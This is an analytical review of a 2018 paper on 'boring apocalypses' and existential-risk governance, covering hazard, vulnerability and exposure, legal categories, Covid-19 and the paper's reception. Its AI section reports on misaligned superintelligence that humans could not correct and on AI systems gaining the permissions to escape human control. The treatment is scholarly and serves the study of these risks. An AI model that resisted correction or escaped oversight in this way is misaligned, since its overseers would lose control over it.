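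The authors' main example of an intended vulnerability is keeping nuclear forces on **launch-on-warning**, ready to fire as soon as their sensors report an attack. In the United States one person has the authority to order a launch, and the early-warning systems that inform the decision can be wrong. Planners know that this could lead to an accidental war, but they accept the danger because it makes their threat more credible. The authors quote the economist Kenneth Boulding's remark that if deterrence "were really stable", it "would cease to deter". Bostrom had made a similar point in 2002, noting that making one's control systems risky can be a strategic advantage.

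"Intention" is a little too strong a word for this. The planners intend to deter an enemy, and they foresee the chance of an accident without wanting one. A criminal lawyer would more likely call that recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

The same difficulty affects the rebuilding of New Orleans, which the authors discuss under intentional exposure. The city lies on the Mississippi, between the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Pontchartrain. After Hurricane Katrina, some people argued for abandoning it. The US government instead encouraged residents to return and spent billions on reconstruction, knowing that the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. But nobody rebuilt New Orleans in order to expose people to floods. The exposure was a side effect of something people wanted for other reasons, so by the authors' own definitions it is direct exposure.

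They do not blame anyone for going back. They argue that people often choose where to live for reasons of culture, history or money rather than survival, and that governments at every level make similar choices. That seems right, although humanity, unlike the residents of New Orleans, has nowhere else to go.

The authors regard the categories further down the table as more open to law and policy, since regulation cannot change the laws of physics. Yet they later suggest that setting aside ontological and intended vulnerabilities would let people concentrate on the most tractable ones. They do not quite settle whether intended vulnerabilities are the easiest to govern or a special case. Launch-on-warning suggests that intended vulnerabilities can be very hard to govern, because the government that would have to give up the weakness wants to have it.

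### Testing the argument

Multiplying the three factors treats them as independent, and they often aren't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all periods are calm, with a hazard of 0.05 and a vulnerability of 0.2, and half are unstable, with a hazard of 0.15 and a vulnerability of 0.8. Exposure is always 0.4. The averages are the same 0.1 and 0.5 as before, so the formula still gives 0.02. But the average risk is actually 0.026, or 30% higher, because hazard and vulnerability are high at the same time.

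American security analysts had this argument about a similar formula, Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Cox (2008) criticised it in the journal *Risk Analysis* for failing to adjust for correlations among its components. Two years later the National Research Council found the formula a sensible way to break risk into parts but inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism. The council accepted that analysts could in principle use conditional probabilities to allow for dependence. But they could not so simply represent feedback, where a choice that affects one factor changes the others. For example, an attacker may look for the weakest target, and the "omnicidal" groups on Liu and colleagues' list might well behave like that.

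In their defence, Liu and colleagues never offered the formula as a calculation, and they stress interaction throughout. But if the formula isn't a calculation, it can't support any claim about how large a risk is. They write that boring apocalypses may prove "more endemic and problematic" than the spectacular kind, which may be true, but they give no estimate for either kind.

Exposure is also hard to define at this scale. An engineer can map which houses stand on a flood plain, but the paper's examples of exposure include war, urbanisation and a lack of political will, which could as easily be classed as hazards or vulnerabilities. When Sundaram and Mani (2025) summarised the paper in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, they included only hazard and vulnerability in the formula.

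"Governing Boring Apocalypses" concedes that even the most fragile society needs something to set off its collapse, but argues that the trigger can be small, perhaps a large number of minor events that nobody notices. This preserves the paper's claim that an existential hazard is unnecessary. But minor shocks happen all the time, so if any of them will do, the hazard factor is close to 1 and gives researchers almost no information. After a collapse, someone could always find a small event to call the trigger. To test the idea, researchers would have to identify the dangerous weakness beforehand, and the paper contains no method for measuring one.

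The authors draw much of their evidence from the collapse of past civilisations. They cite Jared Diamond, who described collapse as a slow process with many interacting causes, and the historian Niall Ferguson, who compared a civilisation to a sandcastle that a single grain can bring down. Ferguson's collapse is sudden, so the two accounts agree only that the cause need not be spectacular. The authors' argument relies on this sense of "boring".

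None of those collapses was an extinction. Liu and colleagues respond that once-separate civilisations have now merged, so a failure that used to stay local could spread across the world. This explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent. Bostrom had asked for that explanation in 2013, arguing that even after a global thermonuclear war one might expect people to rebuild eventually. His own suggestion about exhausted fuels and ores is a possible answer. Liu and colleagues come closest to an answer when they write that overfishing and deforestation could hold back human development in the long run, but they don't argue that the damage would be permanent.

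The fossil record may support them better than history does. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's introduction to the *Futures* special issue, cites research on mass extinctions suggesting that ecological communities must already have lost resilience before an asteroid or volcanic eruptions could wipe them out. Those events were actual extinctions, but of species that could not store food or plan ahead. The paper also mentions that the human population may have fallen to between 3,000 and 10,000 about 70,000 years ago. The figures are controversial, but if they are roughly right, humanity has recovered from very few survivors before. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against counting on another such recovery, because people now depend on one another far more.

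A different problem with the legal categories is that negligence presupposes a duty of care, and an omission normally counts in law only if someone had a duty to act. When mudslides killed people in Tyrnauz, the European Court of Human Rights could identify the state that should have protected them. It is much harder to say who has a duty to provide humanity with a more varied food supply. The farmers, seed companies, governments and shoppers who sustain monocultures each contribute a little, and most of them break no rule. Sundaram and Mani think it almost impossible to say with certainty who has the relevant duties for risks on this scale.

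Liu and colleagues do not reply to this. They say that omission, negligence and intention correspond to their categories, and suggest in general terms that rights and responsibility could help reduce existential risk. Lauta partly answers it in his own work on disasters, where he rejects the idea that blame shared by many should fall on no one. But the engineers and officials he had in mind after Katrina already had jobs to do and had failed to do them. For most existential vulnerabilities, legislators would have to create the duty before any catastrophe, because an extinction would leave no one to bring a case.

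## What the framework says about AI, Covid-19 and governance

Liu and colleagues work through the example of artificial intelligence before they introduce their formula. Most of the AI risk research they describe concerned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. If its goals differed from humanity's, people could not persuade or force it to change course, and it might destroy them simply by pursuing those goals efficiently. Researchers therefore asked whether a machine could improve itself in an "intelligence explosion", how soon that might happen, and how to give such a system goals that match human interests (known as alignment).

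Liu and colleagues call this work worthwhile and necessary. Their only objection is that it covers just the most direct route to an existential outcome. A superintelligence could be enough to cause one, but much weaker systems could also contribute.

The main example is surveillance by "narrow" AI, which performs particular tasks. A government could combine automatic hacking, data analysis, remote sensing and drones to catch someone engineering a pandemic, which would reduce one existential risk. A totalitarian regime could use the same tools to find and suppress its opponents. The tools could also unsettle nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side having some weapons the other cannot find and destroy. If AI could locate those weapons, their owner might fear losing them and be tempted to fire first.

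The last route is slower. Automation, propaganda, automated cyberattacks and geopolitical upheaval could leave the public anxious about technology and distrustful of regulators. Governments might then pass rushed and counterproductive rules, or find it harder to cooperate with one another. They also need to cooperate on climate change and synthetic biology, so AI could indirectly raise the risks from those too.

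Later work suggests that the authors chose their examples well. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, a review of catastrophe lists, describes a 2024 exercise in which 32 scientists picked the 15 most important of 96 neglected global issues. Their picks included surveillance states, AI in nuclear weapons systems and AI-generated falsehoods. Their nuclear concern differed slightly from the authors', as they feared faster decisions with less human oversight, and cyberattacks that could lead to accidental launches.

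Liu and colleagues explain how weaker AI could make the world more dangerous, but not why the damage would be permanent. Repression in one country is not an existential outcome, though a worldwide regime that nobody could ever overthrow might be. A nuclear war would be existential only if it left humanity unable to recover.

### Where AI belongs

The 2018 paper classifies AI in three ways. It treats AI as a hazard, because people may create an AI system that endangers humanity. It also lists "misaligned, 'apocalyptic' AI" as an intended vulnerability, in the same row as launch-on-warning, and AI as an indirect exposure of society, alongside nuclear power, nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

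Two of these make sense as different aspects of AI. A system that pursues a harmful goal is a hazard because it is a source of danger. Reliance on AI is an exposure because a failure can reach more of society as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on it.

Listing misaligned AI under intended vulnerability looks like a mistake. A misaligned system has goals its makers did not want, so nobody keeps the misalignment on purpose. If developers keep building powerful systems while knowing they could turn out misaligned, that is recklessness rather than intent, as with launch-on-warning.

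*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides the risk more neatly, into a "state of vulnerability" and a catalyst. In a state of vulnerability, an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to escape human control. The catalyst is misalignment or a malfunction. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the catalyst is the hazard, while the permissions that people give the system create much of the vulnerability and exposure. This division is useful in practice because a company can take permissions away from a system without first solving alignment.

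AI can also be under threat, a possibility the 2018 tables leave out. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, sorts AI systems' weaknesses by origin. External weaknesses include hostile interference that misleads a system's perception, internal ones include worn hardware and defective software, and mixed ones arise when outside pressure exploits an internal fault. An AI system that helps run a power grid could therefore be attacked and, minutes later, endanger the city the grid supplies.

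*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note from the UN's disaster-risk office, avoids the problem by leaving AI out of its list of hazards. It calls AI a "transformative process" that can create, change or amplify hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. That seems the best answer, because "AI" names a whole technology, while the three terms describe parts of a particular disaster. AI can appear under several of them without contradiction, but the classification is uninformative until someone specifies which system, which event and whose vulnerability they mean.

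### Two invented cases

Two invented cases can help test the categories. Neither comes from Liu and colleagues, who are not responsible for any mistakes in applying their terms.

Suppose first that criminals use AI agents to break into the computers of hospitals and town councils. Their methods are old, but AI has made them faster and cheaper, and most of the break-ins succeed because nobody installed a security update or changed a weak password.

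In a cyberattack that uses AI, the attackers and their tools are the hazard, poor security is the vulnerability, and the connected systems are the exposure. Such an attack doesn't require a superintelligence or even a misaligned system, since the AI does what the attackers want. Much of the remedy is to reduce vulnerability, because ordinary good security would stop most of the break-ins.

The 2018 paper had listed weaknesses of this kind. It classifies Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in widely used Intel chips, as an active vulnerability. It classifies software flaws that intelligence services find and keep secret, so that they can attack rival states later, as an intended one. These secret flaws are a much better example of intention than misaligned AI. Keeping them secret may also be getting more dangerous, because a rival with AI tools is more likely to find the same flaw.

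Suppose AI tools find hundreds of flaws in the software that banks use. The banks rush to repair them all, and one badly tested update shuts down a payment network for a day, even though nobody has attacked it. The hazard is the repair itself, which was meant to remove a vulnerability.

Neither case comes close to threatening humanity. They illustrate how ordinary hazards and weaknesses can combine, but because they are invented, they are not evidence of how often that happens or how severe the damage could be. The paper is also dated in that it contains little about general-purpose systems that fall between narrow AI and superintelligence, which make up much of the AI people use in 2026.

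### Adaptation, law and harmful remedies

Mitigation prevents or weakens a hazard, while adaptation makes society better able to withstand it. Liu and colleagues think researchers have undervalued adaptation. Anyone who equates existential risk with hazards large enough to kill everybody will see little point in preparing to withstand one. But if the risk also depends on how vulnerable society is, people can start adapting now instead of waiting for a collapse.

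The authors go further and suggest that adaptation may be preferable to mitigation, partly because the two can happen at the same time. That is a good reason to do both, but it doesn't show that adaptation is better.

The right balance for AI depends on the system. Manual controls, spare equipment and better security would help a country get through an AI-assisted cyberattack, but they would do very little against a superintelligence that could outmanoeuvre everyone. Liu and colleagues accept that for the most extreme hazards, people can only deal with the hazard itself. They don't say whether superintelligence is one of these, though their description suggests it is.

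The authors argue that law matters because vulnerability has social origins. If part of the danger lies in how people organise food, power and government, lawyers have as much to offer as engineers and philosophers. The authors acknowledge that others had already proposed legal and economic measures, including insurance for large catastrophes, taxes and subsidies on technologies, and an international regime for emerging ones. They draft no rule of their own, but they give a reason to look beyond measures designed for a single hazard.

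There does seem to be a gap in the international governance of catastrophic risks. Sundaram and Mani cite a 2020 study by Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, who mapped this governance and found that specific hazards have their own rules, though usually inadequate ones, while the governance of drivers and vulnerabilities is much less clear.

Law can also act on hazards, for example by banning a dangerous line of AI research. Liu and colleagues rather underplay this when they match hazards with technical solutions and vulnerabilities with governance. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises the philosopher Toby Ord for recommending research on aligned general AI instead of delaying or stopping development, even though he ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next 100 years in *The Precipice*.

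Liu and colleagues admit that a remedy can create new risks, and call this "iatrogenesis", the medical term for harm caused by a healer. In one example from their tables, governments spray aerosols into the stratosphere to cool the planet, and temperatures could rise very quickly if the spraying were interrupted. Another example is AI surveillance, which could protect people from engineered pandemics but also help a dictator. Cremer and Kemp have the same worry about Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which discusses surveillance and policing on a vast scale.

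Law can also contribute to the harm, since the authors expect public anxiety about AI to lead to rushed regulation, among other problems. They concede that their approach brings institutions' existing failings into the study of existential risk, and that its added complexity makes responses harder to design. They leave open whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

This is candid, but it gives a government no way to choose between remedies. The authors come closest when they suggest that ordinary improvements in governance may have general benefits and also protect humanity. Sundaram and Mani similarly expect preparation for extreme risks to help with smaller, more frequent ones. A hospital generator, for example, is useful in an ordinary storm even if the catastrophe never comes. Mass surveillance, by contrast, can do harm even if nobody ever tries to engineer a pandemic.

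### The case for starting with hazards

Stauffer and colleagues use the same three terms but think researchers have to start with a hazard to identify the vulnerabilities and exposures that go with it. This is often true. For example, a food reserve would help in a volcanic winter but not in a country whose banks had stopped working. Stauffer and colleagues consulted experts on a UN list of 302 hazards, drew on 254 survey responses, and identified ten hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter and armed conflict. They want governments to concentrate on these ten.

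Others make the case by pointing to limited resources. Cremer and Kemp report that Ord separates direct risks from "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing it, and gives priority to the direct risks. Bostrom warned against spending those resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

The argument is strongest for AI. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10, or roughly 60% of the total. If unaligned AI would overwhelm any society, however well prepared, then reducing existential risk mostly means preventing that one hazard.

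But the figures are subjective, and Ord says they carry significant uncertainty. Cremer and Kemp also object to the division between direct and indirect risks. They argue that nobody understands society well enough to say which catastrophes could change humanity's whole future, given that forecasters struggle to predict GDP even a year ahead.

Their objection also applies to a focus on vulnerabilities. If nobody can tell which catastrophe would be permanent, nobody can tell which vulnerability would make it permanent, and a hazard at least gives researchers something definite to study. The better reply for Liu and colleagues is that reducing a shared vulnerability helps no matter which hazard strikes.

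### Three lessons from Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic gave Liu, Lauta and Maas a real global disaster to compare with their framework. They drew three initial lessons from it in *Apocalypse Now?*, a 2020 article in the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*.

Covid-19 had revealed the limits of international law, international institutions and other actors. The authors look for possible reasons and consider what these failures show about how resilient institutions would be when facing an existential risk. This goes beyond Lauta's writing on Danish emergency powers, which dealt with a single government.

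Covid-19 alone cannot show whether governments would cooperate more or less against a deadlier virus. Institutions that struggled with Covid-19 could reasonably be expected to do worse in something bigger. But a greater threat might make governments more willing to cooperate, or less willing if each feared for its own survival.

The authors use the pandemic to test and refine their boring-apocalypse model, which describes how hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures cause or worsen a disaster. Covid-19 suits this because much the same virus struck very different societies. The 2018 paper had already named two weaknesses that matter in any pandemic: distrust of the authorities, which undermines disaster response, and commercial travel networks, which help pathogens spread.

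Covid-19 did not meet a common definition of a global catastrophe, which requires the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population. Stauffer and colleagues put the death toll at 6 to 20 million, or around 0.1%. The *COVID-19 Project Update* (May 2020) from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Lauta had visited, said that the pandemic did not threaten extinction or the collapse of civilisation, although it exposed a serious lack of preparation.

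Covid-19 can show how the three factors work together, but it can't confirm that an ordinary hazard could lead to an existential outcome. If anything, it is slight evidence against that idea, because the virus reached almost every country and exposed many weaknesses, yet civilisation carried on. A deadlier virus might have done far more damage, but then the hazard itself would explain more of the result.

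The paper draws on the experience of Covid-19 to sketch possible futures for the study and governance of existential risk. It was published in December 2020, when mass vaccination had barely begun, so these were early projections.

### How others used the 2018 paper

In their 2024 anthology, Beard and Hobson introduced the paper by Liu and colleagues as a sketch of "a now widely adopted approach" and pointed to other chapters that use it. That description seems more plausible for the approach than for the paper, which has been cited relatively little. In May 2021 Cremer and Kemp counted 24 citations of it on Google Scholar, compared with 1,046 for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined. They called the comparison imperfect. Bostrom's papers had been out for much longer, but they still averaged about five times as many citations per paper per year. The University of Copenhagen's research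 portal lists 16 citations for the paper from Scopus, whose counts are not comparable with Google Scholar's.

A few authors have built on the paper. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites its examples of narrow AI and sets out to develop the same perspective by tracing indirect routes from existing kinds of AI to existential risk. Outside AI, Lara Mani and colleagues borrowed the term "existential vulnerabilities" in a 2021 study of volcanoes. They identified places where shipping lanes, undersea cables and other critical systems run close to volcanoes, so that a moderate eruption could have worldwide effects. This may be the best use of the idea so far, because it identifies specific weaknesses before a disaster.

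Sundaram and Mani call the framing "influential for numerous authors" and cite two examples, the volcano study and a 2022 paper on climate change by Kemp and others. Their judgement is informed but not independent, because Mani led the volcano study, Kemp and both reviewers have worked at the Cambridge centre, and the reviewers thank Maas for his support. Much of the documented influence therefore comes from one research community.

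The UN's use of similar language is weaker evidence of the framework's influence. Stauffer and colleagues cite the Covid-19 article, but credit the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability to the UN's terminology for disaster risk reduction. Liu and colleagues had taken the same terms from disaster research, so the similarity may only reflect a shared source. *The Loss of Control Playbook* also resembles their framework in describing a vulnerable society and a catalyst, but this does not establish that it drew on the 2018 paper.

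Shahar Avin and colleagues classify catastrophes by the systems they affect, how they spread and why prevention fails. Sundaram and Mani write that this took Liu and colleagues' approach "further", but the influence probably ran the other way. Avin's paper appeared in February 2018, two months before Liu and colleagues' paper, which cites it.

Cremer and Kemp agree only partly with Liu and colleagues. They also think the field has relied too heavily on Bostrom's framework, and they mention the 2018 paper as one of the few alternatives. But their main complaint is about Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Liu and colleagues largely accept. Cremer and Kemp argue that it builds in moral views most people don't hold, such as the belief that a future without great technological progress would be a catastrophe.
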